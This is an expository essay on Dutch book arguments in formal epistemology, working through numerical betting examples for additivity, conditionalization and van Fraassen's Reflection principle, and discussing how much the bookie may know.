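# Clairvoyant bookies, efficiently computable traders and the case for trusting one's future beliefs

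## Credences, bets and the principle of trusting one's future beliefs

In the philosophy of probability, a Dutch book argument is an argument that some pattern of belief is irrational because a person who held it would regard as fair a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, mentioned the idea in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. Nobody is sure where the name comes from. One story, mostly guesswork, traces it to the reputation of seventeenth-century Dutch merchants and actuaries for being canny.

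Philosophers first used these arguments to defend the ordinary laws of probability, and later to defend rules for changing one's beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used one to defend a principle he called Reflection, under which people should trust the beliefs they will hold in the future. Many philosophers who accept the earlier arguments resist his, and part of the disagreement is about how much the imagined betting opponent may know.

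### Credence as a price

People believe things more or less firmly, and philosophers put a number on this, a credence, which runs from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). To make the number mean something, they treat it as a price. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the plainest case: his credence that a coin will land heads is ½, so he values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents. In general, someone with credence q in a claim should pay q times S for a bet that pays S if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. They should also be willing to sell the bet at that price. The opponent, whom the literature calls the bookie, decides which side to take and how large to make the stake. (At a real racetrack the bookie posts the odds. Here the reasoner posts them and the bookie picks them off.)

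A bet that pays $1 if a claim is true is fair to the buyer when its price in dollars equals their credence in the claim. Someone with credence 0.4 who pays $0.40 has, by their own estimate, a 0.4 chance of gaining $0.60 and a 0.6 chance of losing $0.40, so their expected profit is zero.

Real people do not price bets this neatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, since he would have to walk home if he lost both. Defenders usually reply by measuring the stakes in units of what the person values instead of dollars, or by imagining a reasoner who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Both replies have problems, but the arithmetic needs some assumption that makes the value of several bets together equal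 the sum of their individual values.

### A Dutch book made all at once

The laws of probability require every credence to be at least 0 and the credence in a logical certainty to be 1. By the law of additivity, if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each.

Suppose Ana breaks additivity. She is looking at a race with several horses, and her credence that Comet will win is 0.4. Her credence that Dancer will win is also 0.4. Only one horse can win, so her credence that the winner will be Comet or Dancer ought to be 0.8, but it is 0.6. The bookie sells her a $1 bet on Comet for $0.40 and a $1 bet on Dancer for $0.40, and then buys from her, for $0.60, a $1 bet on "Comet or Dancer". Ana has paid out $0.80 and taken in $0.60, and the race cannot help her:

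| Winner | Bet on Comet | Bet on Dancer | Bet she sold on "Comet or Dancer" | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.20 |
| Dancer | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.20 |
| Another horse | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.20 |

With stakes of $1,000 she would lose $200. If her credence in "Comet or Dancer" had been too high, say 0.9, the bookie would have reversed each of his trades, and she would have lost $0.10 per dollar of stake. Each bet is fair at her own prices, but she loses because those prices are inconsistent with one another.

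The same trick works against any violation of the laws of probability, a result known as the Dutch book theorem. The theorem alone gives no reason to obey the laws, because it doesn't rule out that people who obey them can also be made to lose. Hájek compares this to arguing that you should keep a rule because everyone who breaks it eventually dies, when everyone who keeps it dies too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman filled this gap in 1955 by independently proving that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the laws.

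The bookie in this story only needs to read three prices off Ana's list and do some subtraction. He doesn't need to know anything about either horse.

### Conditionalization

The laws of probability govern credences at a single time. To say how they should change, one needs the idea of a conditional credence: the credence in A on the supposition that E is true. For any E with a credence above 0,

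P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

The conditional credence in A given E can also be read as the price one would pay for a bet that pays $1 if A and E are both true, pays nothing if E is true and A is false, and is refunded if E is false.

Ana wonders whether it will rain tomorrow. She has not yet looked at the barometer in the hall. Her credences are 0.4 that the barometer is falling and it will rain, 0.1 that it is falling and tomorrow will be dry, 0.1 that it is steady and it will rain, and 0.4 that it is steady and tomorrow will be dry. So her credence in rain is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Her credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and given a steady one it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

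Conditionalization is the rule that someone who learns E, and nothing more, should set their credence in A to their old credence in A given E. If Ana sees the barometer falling, her credence in rain should go from 0.5 to 0.8. The words "and nothing more" matter because if she also learns that her nephew has been playing with the barometer, she must conditionalize on both facts, and her new credence may not be 0.8.

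David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for this rule, and Paul Teller first reported the argument in print in 1973. Unlike in the horse race, the bookie trades with the reasoner twice, before and after she learns whether E is true, so philosophers call it a diachronic Dutch book, or a Dutch strategy. It works against someone who has settled beforehand on some other way of responding to E. Van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that if she has made no such commitment, the bookie cannot tell how she will respond and so has no strategy that guarantees a profit.

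### Reflection

Van Fraassen's own principle is about credences in one's credences. Write P for a reasoner's present credences and P′ for the ones she will have at some later time. Reflection is the requirement that

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r,

for every claim A and every number r such that she now gives some positive credence to ending up with credence r in A. In words: on the supposition that she will later believe A to degree r, she should now believe A to degree r.

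Reflection holds in the case of Ana and her barometer. Suppose she is sure that she will read the glass correctly this evening and conditionalize on what she sees. Then her evening credence in rain will be 0.8 exactly when the glass is falling, and her present credence in rain given a falling glass is already 0.8. So her present credence in rain, given that her evening credence will be 0.8, is also 0.8. The same holds for 0.2 and a steady glass. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves the general result that, under some idealizing assumptions, a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must satisfy Reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalize and that the evidence will be true. One of these assumptions is that she knows her own present credences. Van Fraassen's principle does not require these certainties, so it also covers people who suspect that they will respond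 badly to evidence.

Van Fraassen proposed the principle of trusting one's future beliefs in "Belief and the Will", and defended it by treating a stated judgement as something like a promise. A man who promises to repay a loan but adds that he probably won't has undermined his promise. On van Fraassen's view, someone who gives her opinion while disowning the opinions she expects to hold later similarly fails to stand behind herself as a judge.

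There is also a more everyday argument for the principle. Spohn (2023) observes that if your later self has gathered evidence and is better informed than you are, you should treat it as an expert, much as you would defer to a forecaster who had seen tonight's satellite pictures. But he adds that later selves are not always better informed, because people forget things, get tired, take drugs and are brainwashed. If you are sure that a pill will leave you convinced you can fly, that gives you no reason to think now that you will be able to fly.

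In 1984 van Fraassen defended the principle mainly with a diachronic Dutch book, in which some bets are placed now and another once the later credence has formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this argument is widely disputed, even by philosophers who think the betting arguments for the laws of probability and for conditionalization have force. Van Fraassen (1995) generalized the principle and argued for it without Dutch books. He noted that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who could foresee that the Sirens' song would derange him.

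### The expectation form

Writers often gloss Reflection as the requirement that one's present credence should equal one's expected later credence. Briggs introduces it this way, with the word "roughly" attached. The gloss does follow from the principle. Suppose the later credence in A will be one of finitely many values r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. By the laws of probability, the present credence in A is the sum, over these values, of

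P(A | P′(A) = rᵢ) × P(P′(A) = rᵢ).

Reflection lets us replace the left-hand factor with rᵢ each time, and what remains is

P(A) = r₁ × P(P′(A) = r₁) + … + rₙ × P(P′(A) = rₙ).

The right-hand side is the average of the possible later credences, each weighted by how likely the reasoner now thinks it is. For Ana it comes to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is her present credence in rain. (The finite list does some work here. If the later credence could take any value in a continuous range, each exact value might have probability zero, and Reflection as stated would not apply to any of them.)

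One can also argue for the expectation form directly, without a bookie. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, starts from the premise that it is irrational to hold a credence when some other credence is closer to every credence you might come to have. For example, if all your possible later credences in rain are below 0.3, a present credence of 0.5 looks hard to defend, since 0.3 is closer to each of them. Together with an assumption about how to measure closeness, this premise implies that your present credence should be the average of the credences your updating rule would give you, weighted by how likely you think each piece of evidence is.

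The converse is false, however: a reasoner can satisfy the expectation form and violate Reflection as badly as it is possible to violate it. Let A be the claim that a fair coin, already tossed and now under a cup, landed heads. Ana's credence in A is 0.5. She is certain that by noon a prankster will have looked under the cup and convinced her of the opposite of what he saw, so that her noon credence in heads will be 1 if the coin landed tails and 0 if it landed heads. Her expected noon credence is

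1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5,

and this equals her present credence, as the expectation form requires. Now take the supposition that at noon she will be certain of heads. This happens only if the coin landed tails. So her present credence in heads, given a noon credence of 1, is 0, where Reflection requires it to be 1.

Ana's present credences obey the laws of probability. She gives 0.5 to "heads, and I will be sure of tails", 0.5 to "tails, and I will be sure of heads", and 0 to everything else. She is also right not to trust the beliefs she will have at noon, given what she believes about the prankster.

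The example relies on the coin being fair. If her present credence in heads were 0.3, the same prankster would give her a 0.7 chance of ending up certain of heads, so her expected noon credence would be 0.7 and the expectation form would fail too. The example does not require certainty, however. If Ana is bound to read a barometer backwards, so that her evening credence in rain is 0.8 when the barometer is steady and 0.2 when it is falling, her expected evening credence is still 0.5, but her present credence in rain given an evening credence of 0.8 is 0.2.

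This is a problem for one defence of Reflection. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock (1994) imagined Rational Joe, who makes mistakes in weighing evidence but thinks himself as likely to err upwards as downwards, and by the same amount on average. In Briggs's retelling, Joe therefore obeys Reflection. But errors that balance overall imply only the expectation form, since the prankster's errors also balance overall. To get Reflection, Joe must be confident of something much stronger, that his errors balance at each later credence separately. For example, among the occasions on which he ends up at 0.8, the overestimates must offset the underestimates.

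### Which bookies count

The betting argument for Reflection has to bear on the principle itself, not just on the average. It also requires a more capable bookie than the one at the horse race, who needed to know only Ana's posted prices. A bookie at the other extreme has fixed the race and can take money from anyone who will bet with him, however sensible their credences. Nobody would blame the bettor for those losses. A bookie between these extremes knows nothing special about horses or weather but knows, before the bettor does, what she will believe tomorrow. More recent work has added a different kind of opponent, a trader who may use any strategy that does not take too long to compute. Whether a guaranteed loss counts against a reasoner's attitude to her future beliefs depends on which of these opponents she ought to be safe from.

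## Constructing the bets against someone who doubts their future beliefs

If Ana violates Reflection, she thinks in the morning that if her evening price for a bet on rain reaches a certain level, that price will be wrong. A bookie can trade on that opinion. This is better for him than buying the bet from her in the morning and hoping to sell it back at a higher price in the evening, which is speculation because her price may fall instead.

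Suppose that this morning Ana has credence 0.2 that by evening her credence in rain tomorrow will be 0.5. She knows that evenings make her gloomy, so her credence in rain, conditional on reaching 0.5, is only 0.25, whereas Reflection requires it to be 0.5.

### The three bets

Ana posts her prices and the bookie decides what to buy and sell, as at the horse race. Zollman and Dorst (2024) call this the sportsbook version of the argument in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, and assume that the posted prices are always the agent's actual credences. Ana also accepts every bet that is fair by the credences she has when the bookie offers it.

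In the morning, the bookie buys a conditional bet on rain from Ana, with a $40 stake, at her price of 0.25 × $40 = $10. If her evening credence in rain is 0.5, she keeps the $10 but must pay him $40 if it rains. If her evening credence is anything else, she returns the $10.

Also in the morning, he sells her a $10 side bet that her evening credence will be 0.5. Her price is 0.2 × $10 = $2.

In the evening he looks at her price for rain. If it is 0.5, he sells her an ordinary $40 bet on rain for $20. Otherwise he offers her nothing.

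| Ana's gains and losses | Evening credence 0.5, rain | Evening credence 0.5, dry | Any other evening credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet (she sells) | −$30 | +$10 | $0 |
| Side bet (she buys) | +$8 | +$8 | −$2 |
| Evening bet (she buys) | +$20 | −$20 | no bet |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Each bet is fair when she makes it. Supposing she reaches 0.5, the conditional bet gives her a 0.25 chance of losing $30 and a 0.75 chance of gaining $10, which average to zero. The side bet gives her a 0.2 chance of gaining $8 and a 0.8 chance of losing $2. In the evening, if she is at 0.5, she has an equal chance of gaining or losing $20.

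### Where the two dollars go

The core of the scheme is the conditional bet and the evening bet. If Ana reaches 0.5, she has sold a $40 bet on rain for $10 and bought an identical one for $20. Whatever she wins on one bet she loses on the other, so she is down $10 whether or not it rains.

With only the first two bets, however, she would lose $10 if she reaches 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Some writers count this as a weak kind of Dutch book, since the bookie could not lose and might win, but her loss is not guaranteed. The side bet costs her $2 whatever happens and pays her $10 if she reaches 0.5, which cancels her loss on the other two bets. In effect she buys insurance against her own evening opinion at a price she thinks fair, and she ends up losing $2 in every case.

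One can also see that the bookie has his profit before lunch. The conditional bet is really a package of two ordinary bets. One pays $40 if it rains and Ana's evening credence is 0.5, and costs 0.2 × 0.25 × $40 = $2. The other pays $10 if her evening credence is anything but 0.5, and costs 0.8 × $10 = $8. It supplies the refund. (Zollman and Dorst do without lapsing bets altogether and tie conditional credences to ordinary ones through the ratio formula.) Selling the refund bet for $8 is the same as buying, for $2, a $10 bet that she *will* be at 0.5. She has also bought the side bet, which is another bet of exactly that kind. So her morning's business comes to this:

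- She has sold, for $2, a $40 bet on "it rains and my evening credence is 0.5".
- She has bought, for $4, a $20 bet on "my evening credence is 0.5".

She is now $2 poorer, whatever happens later. If she doesn't reach 0.5, neither bet pays. If she does, she collects $20 and spends it on the evening bet. If it then rains, she collects $40 and pays it out on the bet she sold that morning.

### The general formula

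Briggs sets out the strategy for any claim A. Let r be the later credence at which the reasoner violates Reflection, n her present credence in A given that she will reach r, and d her present credence that she will reach r:

n = P(A | P′(A) = r)

d = P(P′(A) = r)

When r is greater than n, the reasoner's gains and losses for each dollar of stake are these:

| | Later credence r, A true | Later credence r, A false | Later credence not r |
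|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | −(1 − n) | +n | 0 |
| Side bet | +(1 − d)(r − n) | +(1 − d)(r − n) | −d(r − n) |
| Later bet | +(1 − r) | −r | no bet |
| Total | −d(r − n) | −d(r − n) | −d(r − n) |

In the first two columns, the conditional bet and the later bet add up to −(r − n), and the side bet gives back all but a fraction d of that. The bookie's sure gain is therefore d(r − n) per dollar. In the rain example, this is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.05 per dollar, or $2 on $40.

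The morning's trades give the same answer more directly. For each dollar of stake, the reasoner sells a bet on "A, and I reach r" for d × n. She then buys a bet that pays r dollars if she reaches r, just enough to buy the same bet on A later. This second bet costs her d × r, so she loses the difference between the two prices.

Ana's sure loss depends on how far she distrusts the later credence and how likely she thinks she is to have it. A small d makes the loss per dollar staked small, but the bookie sets the stake, and with a $4,000 bet on rain she would lose $200.

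### When the later credence is too low

Suppose instead that Ana is unduly cheerful in the evenings, so that her morning credence in rain, given an evening credence of 0.5, is 0.75. Now r is below n and the formula is negative, so the bookie should take the other side of each bet in Briggs's table. He sells her the conditional bet for $30 in the morning and, if her evening credence is 0.5, buys a bet on rain from her for $20. She again loses $10 on the two bets, and the side bet again turns this into a sure loss of $2.

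Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, says that all the bets are reversed in this case. This is right about the algebra but can mislead, because the quantity r − n in the side bet has also changed sign, so reversing that bet gives back the original. Ana has to bet *on* reaching 0.5 in both cases, because that is where her other bets lose money.

Because the bookie can choose his direction separately for each later credence, he can also exploit people whose errors balance. For example, Ana satisfies the expectation form of Reflection if the prankster will convince her by noon of the opposite of how the coin landed. But the bookie can run a strategy for each possible noon credence on the same morning. For a noon credence of 1, r is 1, n is 0 and d is 0.5, so she loses 50 cents per dollar. For a noon credence of 0, r is 0, n is 1 and d is again 0.5, so he reverses his trades and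 she loses another 50 cents.

The average doesn't reveal this because positive and negative terms cancel. If there are finitely many possible later credences, the sum of d(r − n) over all of them is the reasoner's expected later credence minus her present credence. For the prankster's victim, this is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The bookie collects the absolute value of each term, so plus 50 cents and minus 50 cents make him a dollar. Anyone who violates the expectation form is also open to the strategy, because a nonzero sum must have at least one nonzero term.

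### When the construction works

Briggs lists three conditions. The reasoner must give positive credence to reaching r. Her credence in A conditional on reaching r must be defined. And she must be disposed to change her beliefs in a way that leaves her with a definite credence in A at the later time.

If d is zero, the loss is also zero. The conditional credence is then undefined under the ratio formula, which would require dividing by zero, so the first two conditions are equivalent for anyone who takes that formula as the definition. They are distinct for philosophers who treat conditional credence as more basic than a ratio.

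The requirement that d be positive can fail in the continuous case, where each exact later credence may have probability zero, but the bookie can bet on a range instead. Suppose Ana has credence 0.2 that her evening credence in rain will be from 0.45 to 0.55, and credence 0.25 in rain given that it is. The bookie buys a $40 bet on rain from her for $10, to be called off if her evening credence is outside that range. He also sells her, for $1.60, a side bet that pays (0.45 − 0.25) × $40 = $8 if it is inside. If it is outside, she loses the $1.60. If it is inside, she will pay at least 0.45 × $40 = $18 in the evening to buy back the bet she sold for $10. That loses her at least $8, which the side bet's payoff at most offsets, so she is again down at least $1.60, and more if her evening credence is above 0.45. This version requires her conditional credence to be outside the range.

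The condition that the later credence be defined is a little puzzling. Presumably it is there because, if Ana had no credence in rain by evening, the parties could dispute whether to settle the side bet as a loss. But if they agreed in advance that having no credence counts as not having a credence of 0.5, the conditional bet would lapse and she would lose her $2 as before.

Briggs also assumes that d is less than 1, but the strategy works without this assumption. If Ana were sure that a pill would raise her credence that she can fly from 0.01 to 0.99, the bookie could buy from her, for 1 cent, a bet that pays $1 if she can fly, and sell it back to her for 99 cents after she took the pill. She would think he needed no side bet, because she is certain that her credence will rise to 0.99.

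### What the bookie has to see

The bookie plans his bets in the morning using three numbers. He picks 0.5 because Ana violates Reflection at that level, and the other two, 0.25 and 0.2, are already on her board. He doesn't need to forecast her evening credence. His $2 is equally safe whether he thinks her credence will be 0.1 or has no view.

In the evening the bookie reads her price for rain and either sells her a bet or does nothing. He follows instructions such as "if her price is 0.5, sell", which don't require him to know her price beforehand. The literature calls this scheme a strategy because the bookie commits to a rule, and the bets he makes depend on the price he finds.

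Zollman and Dorst describe the general setting for bets over time in much the same way. In their account, neither the bookie nor the agent knows in advance what the agent's later credences will be, but both know what they would be in each possible case. The bookie who exploits Ana does not use even this conditional knowledge. He needs to know less than the bookie who exploits people for failing to conditionalize, who must know beforehand which way they will depart from the rule. He is not clairvoyant either, since he does not know Ana's evening credence before she does.

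The bookie does have to read the evening price correctly. Rescorla calls this the credal access assumption. It says that the bookie learns, at the later time, whether the credence equals r. Suppose Ana's evening credence is 0.5, but the bookie misreads the board and goes home. She still has her two morning bets, with nothing to offset them. If the day is dry, she makes $10 on the conditional bet and $8 on the side bet, for a total gain of $18. If it rains, she loses $22.

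Suppose he makes the opposite mistake and offers her the evening bet for $20 when her credence is not 0.5. If her credence is 0.3, she thinks the bet is overpriced and turns it down, and he keeps his $2. If it is 0.7, she thinks the bet is a bargain and takes it. The conditional bet has lapsed by then, so if it rains, he owes her $40 with nothing to offset it, and she finishes $18 ahead.

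## What the bookie must know at each step

The strategy against people who fail to conditionalize is older than the one that exploits Ana's distrust of her evening beliefs, and it requires the bookie to know more. David Lewis, who devised it, also limited what the bookie may know, and much of the later disagreement is about what that limit should be.

### Lewis's strategy

Lewis (1999) recalls in *Why conditionalize?* that he wrote the argument in 1972 as a course handout. He assumed it was well known, couldn't find it in print, and reconstructed it for himself. Teller published it with Lewis's permission. The handout is about conditionalization, not Reflection.

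Ana again has credence 0.5 that the barometer is falling, and 0.8 in rain given that it is. Suppose she under-reacts to barometers, so that if she sees it falling, her credence in rain will go to 0.6. The bookie knows this. In the morning he sells her a $1 bet on rain for $0.80, which he will refund if the barometer is steady. In the evening, if the barometer is falling, he buys the bet back for $0.60, so she has lost $0.20. If it is steady, she gets her refund and has lost nothing.

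This works because, as Lewis points out, a bet on rain that lapses unless the barometer is falling has the same outcome as waiting until evening and then buying an ordinary bet on rain if and only if the barometer is falling. Ana is paying $0.80 for something she could have for $0.60 by waiting.

To make her loss certain, the bookie also sells her a side bet in the morning. It costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if the barometer is falling.

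| Ana's gains and losses | Falling, rain | Falling, dry | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet (she buys) | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | $0 |
| Evening bet (she sells) | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | no bet |
| Side bet (she buys) | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

In general, the sure loss per dollar of stake equals the gap between the two credences multiplied by the present credence in the evidence (Skyrms 1993, *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*). Here that is 0.2 × 0.5. If Ana over-reacted to barometers, the bookie would reverse the first two bets and keep the side bet.

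In the morning, the bookie needs to know Ana's prices, what she might learn, and the credence she would adopt on learning each thing. In the evening, he needs to know what she learned. In Skyrms's treatment, the bookie can know in the morning how she would respond to each observation because she publishes her updating rule, a function from possible observations to new prices.

### No more than Ana knows

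Lewis allows the bookie to know as much as the person he is exploiting, but no more. This rules out a bookie who has fixed the race, for example.

Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* gives an example of a sure loss that is no evidence of irrationality. Someone with credence 0.6 in a claim pays $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. Evidence then lowers her credence to 0.4, and she pays $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is false. She has spent $1.20 and will collect $1. But the evidence could have raised her credence instead, in which case she wouldn't have bought the second bet, so a bookie who knew only what she knew could not have counted on her loss.

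The limit applies in the evening as well. Suppose the bookie can see tonight's satellite picture and Ana can't. Given a falling barometer, her credence that the picture shows clear skies is 0.2. Her credence in rain is 0.4 given a falling barometer and a clear picture, and 0.9 given a falling barometer and a cloudy one. These average to 0.8, her credence in rain given a falling barometer alone. In the morning the bookie buys from her, for $0.40, a $1 bet on rain that is called off unless the barometer is falling and the picture is clear. If both happen, he sells the bet back in the evening. Ana has seen only the barometer, so she pays $0.80 and is down $0.40. In the morning the bookie also sells her a side bet that pays $0.40 if both happen. Her credence that they will is 0.1, so the side bet costs her $0.04, and she loses $0.04 overall whatever happens.

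Ana has conditionalized on everything she learned. To be safe from this bookie, she would have to respond to a picture nobody has shown her, so his profit doesn't show that she updated badly. But if she sees the picture, ignores it and stays at 0.8, he can make the same trades and take the same four cents without using any information she lacks. Lewis published the handout after all because some readers of Teller's version still wondered why the argument requires conditionalizing on one's total evidence, no more and no less. The reason is that the bookie may not use information the agent lacks.

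Lewis's strategy assumes that the things Ana might learn exclude one another, as "falling" and "steady" do. Gallow points out that if they can overlap, people who conditionalize can be exploited too. Suppose Comet, Dancer and Ember have run a race that Ana missed, and she has a credence of ⅓ that each horse won. A steward is going to name one losing horse, and everyone knows that he will not name Comet. Whether Ana learns that Dancer lost or that Ember lost, conditionalizing on it raises her credence that Comet won to ½. So a bookie who knows no more than she does can buy a $6 bet on Comet from her for $2 before the announcement and sell it back for $3 afterwards.

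Ana can avoid this familiar mistake by conditionalizing on the fact that the steward *named* Dancer, which makes the possible items of evidence exclude one another again. Her credence in Comet then stays at ⅓, provided he would have been equally likely to name either loser if Comet had won. This fix requires her to have credences about what she will learn, and Gallow notes that a person might have credences about how a die landed but none about what she herself learns about it. He argues that cases of overlapping evidence do arise, and that the betting argument for conditionalization is therefore invalid. The steward's case seems to me too weak to support that conclusion, because it has a fix, but it does show that the bookie's list is a substantive assumption.

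### Which way she will err

The bookie must choose in the morning whether to sell Ana the conditional bet or buy it from her. Lewis credits the philosophers Kaplan and Harman with the objection that the bookie must therefore know in which direction she will depart from conditionalization.

Suppose he expects her credence to move to 0.6 and sells her the conditional bet for $0.80, but she over-reacts and moves to 0.9. To close his position he has to buy the bet back for $0.90, so he loses $0.10. If he also sold her the side bet, he loses another $0.10 on that. He can refuse to buy the bet back, but then he is gambling on the weather.

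He doesn't need the exact figure. If he knows only that she will end up below 0.8, the conditional bet and the evening bet together can't lose him money, and they will make him a profit if the barometer is falling. To guarantee a profit, he needs a bound lower than 0.8. If he knows that she will end up no higher than 0.7, he can also sell her a side bet for $0.05 that pays $0.10 if the barometer is falling, and she will lose at least $0.05 in every case.

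The objection has force because, under Lewis's own limit, the bookie can't know how Ana would respond to a falling barometer if she doesn't know herself. Lewis replied that not knowing how one would update is another kind of irrationality. He may be right, but the bets don't support that claim. They show only that someone who knows she will depart from conditionalization in a particular way can be made to lose.

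Van Fraassen had pointed out that a person with no settled rule is safe from the bookie, and he sees nothing irrational about her. The part of his *Laws and Symmetry* that deals with belief is titled "Belief as Rational but Lawless". In *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, Kvanvig summarizes the position as the view that anyone who follows a rule for revising beliefs must follow a Bayesian one, but nobody has to follow a rule to be rational. He argues that van Fraassen's case against non-Bayesian rules is unsound, and that allowing people to do without rules leads to a fatal dilemma, because new information can overturn a good inference without showing that any of its premises were false.

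Skyrms agrees with van Fraassen on the narrower question of what the bets prove. Lewis's proof shows that conditionalization is the only safe rule for someone in Ana's situation who has a rule, but not that she must have one. Gallow's presentation of the argument lists as a separate premise that ideally rational people conform to some norm for revising their beliefs, which van Fraassen denies.

Whether someone who updates at random can be exploited depends on which bets are available. Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, notes that Lewis's proof doesn't cover her, and Gallow says that she can't be exploited. Suppose that if Ana sees a falling barometer, she will toss a coin to decide between a credence in rain of 0.6 and one of 0.9, and that she would never reach either figure otherwise. She knows the coin has nothing to do with the weather, so her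 credence in rain given that she ends up at 0.6 is the same as her credence given a falling barometer, 0.8. If she posts prices for claims about her own evening credence, the strategy against people who violate Reflection will cost her 7.5 cents per dollar of stake.

A person without a rule who trusts her later judgement is better placed. Say she thinks that, if the barometer is falling, she has a one-third chance of settling on 0.6 and a two-thirds chance of settling on 0.9, and that either figure would be the right one if she settled on it. Her present credence in rain given a falling barometer is then

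0.6 × ⅓ + 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.8,

and the bookie has nothing to trade on. This seems to be the sort of person van Fraassen wants to defend, and it would explain how he can reject rules for changing one's beliefs while insisting that people trust the results.

### The prescient bookie

David Christensen, in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), showed that a clairvoyant bookie, whom he called "prescient", can beat even a perfect conditionalizer.

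Suppose Ana no longer under-reacts. Her credence in rain is 0.5 this morning and will be 0.8 or 0.2 tonight, depending on the barometer. She thinks an ordinary bookie who buys a $1 bet on rain from her now and plans to sell it back tonight is as likely to lose $0.30 as to gain it. The prescient bookie knows tonight's price. If it is $0.80, he buys now and sells back tonight. If it is $0.20, he sells now and buys back tonight. Ana loses $0.30 in both cases, whether or not it rains.

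She could protect herself only by never changing her price, because any rise or fall gives the bookie a profit equal to the size of the change, however good her reasons for it. Christensen called the rule that one's credences should never change Calcification, and nobody thinks it is a requirement of rationality. Someone who followed it would not change her credence in rain even after seeing a barometer fall or a downpour begin.

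Lewis's limit excludes this bookie. In the morning Ana doesn't know whether her evening credence will be 0.8 or 0.2, because she doesn't know what the barometer will show. Since she will certainly read it correctly, a bookie who knows her evening credence in the morning is in effect trading on that evening's reading.

So a defender of Reflection can't argue merely that a bookie who knew her later credences could make her lose. The strategy against violators of Reflection stays within Lewis's limit because it doesn't need that knowledge.

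### A bookie who knows only the range

A bookie doesn't always need clairvoyance to buy from Ana now and sell back to her later. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, calls such a pair of transactions a double trade. His example is a small boy, Pierino, who values one block as much as three marbles. Everyone, including Pierino, knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. Today he trades three marbles for a block. In a year he trades nine blocks to get the three marbles back. He ends up with the marbles he started with and eight fewer blocks.

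The person who trades with Pierino knows nothing that the boy doesn't, and neither of them needs to know the exact later price. Suppose Ana's credence in rain is 0.5 and she is certain that a visit from her gloomy neighbour will raise it to somewhere from 0.6 to 0.8 by evening. The bookie pays her $0.50 for a $1 bet on rain and sells it back in the evening at her new price, making a sure profit of at least $0.10. If she thought that her credence might also fall to 0.4, he could lose $0.10 on the same trades.

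Van Fraassen concludes that someone is open to a double trade with a sure loss if and only if her present credence lies outside the interval spanned by the credences she thinks she might have later. His General Reflection Principle requires it to lie inside that interval. The race steward's announcement led Ana to violate the principle, since her present credence in Comet was ⅓ and both of her possible later credences were ½.

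Van Fraassen stopped resting his case on bets because they tie a question about opinion to a theory of decision that may be too simple. He still found them useful for dramatizing the point, but he made his main argument through a weather forecaster, Piero. At 6 p.m. Piero announces a 50 per cent chance of rain. Someone who reads his training manual works out that his 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20 per cent whatever data arrive overnight. People who can't wait until morning use the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, but Piero's own procedures guarantee that it is too high. Van Fraassen thinks a professional can't be comfortable with this, whether or not anyone is betting. The principle also covers forecasters with vague opinions, such as "about 80 per cent, give or take five".

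It is a much weaker principle than the original. The prankster's victim satisfies it, since her credence of 0.5 in heads lies between 0 and 1. So does someone whose credence is 0.5 now and who thinks her later credence is 99 per cent likely to be 0.9 and 1 per cent likely to be 0.1. She badly violates the expectation form, but the range does not depend on how likely each later credence is.

### Several prices at once

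A bookie can do better by looking at all of Ana's prices together. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, considers a version of the principle for whole sets of credences. It requires every present credence to be a weighted average of the corresponding later ones. Any weights that add up to 1 are allowed, but they must be the same for every claim.

To see why this requires more, suppose Ana's credence is 0.3 that Comet will win on Saturday and 0.6 that Comet's jockey will win the season's prize. She is certain that by Saturday night she will be sure of both or sure that both are false. Each present credence lies between 0 and 1, so she satisfies van Fraassen's principle. But no single set of weights can produce 0.3 for one claim and 0.6 for the other, because the two later credences are always equal. The bookie buys a $1 bet on Comet from her for $0.30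 and sells her a $1 bet on the jockey for $0.60. On Saturday night he reverses both trades at her new prices. Those prices will be equal, so the reversals cancel out and Ana has lost $0.30.

Pettigrew proves that the same thing happens in general, assuming a finite number of possible later sets of credences. If the reasoner's present set is not a weighted average of them, there is a package of bets that she values more highly now, by some margin, than she will under any of the later sets. The bookie sells her the package today and buys it back later for less. He needs to know what the possible later sets are, but not which one she will have, and he buys back the same package in every case. If her present set is a weighted average of the possible later sets, no strategy of this kind guarantees a loss.

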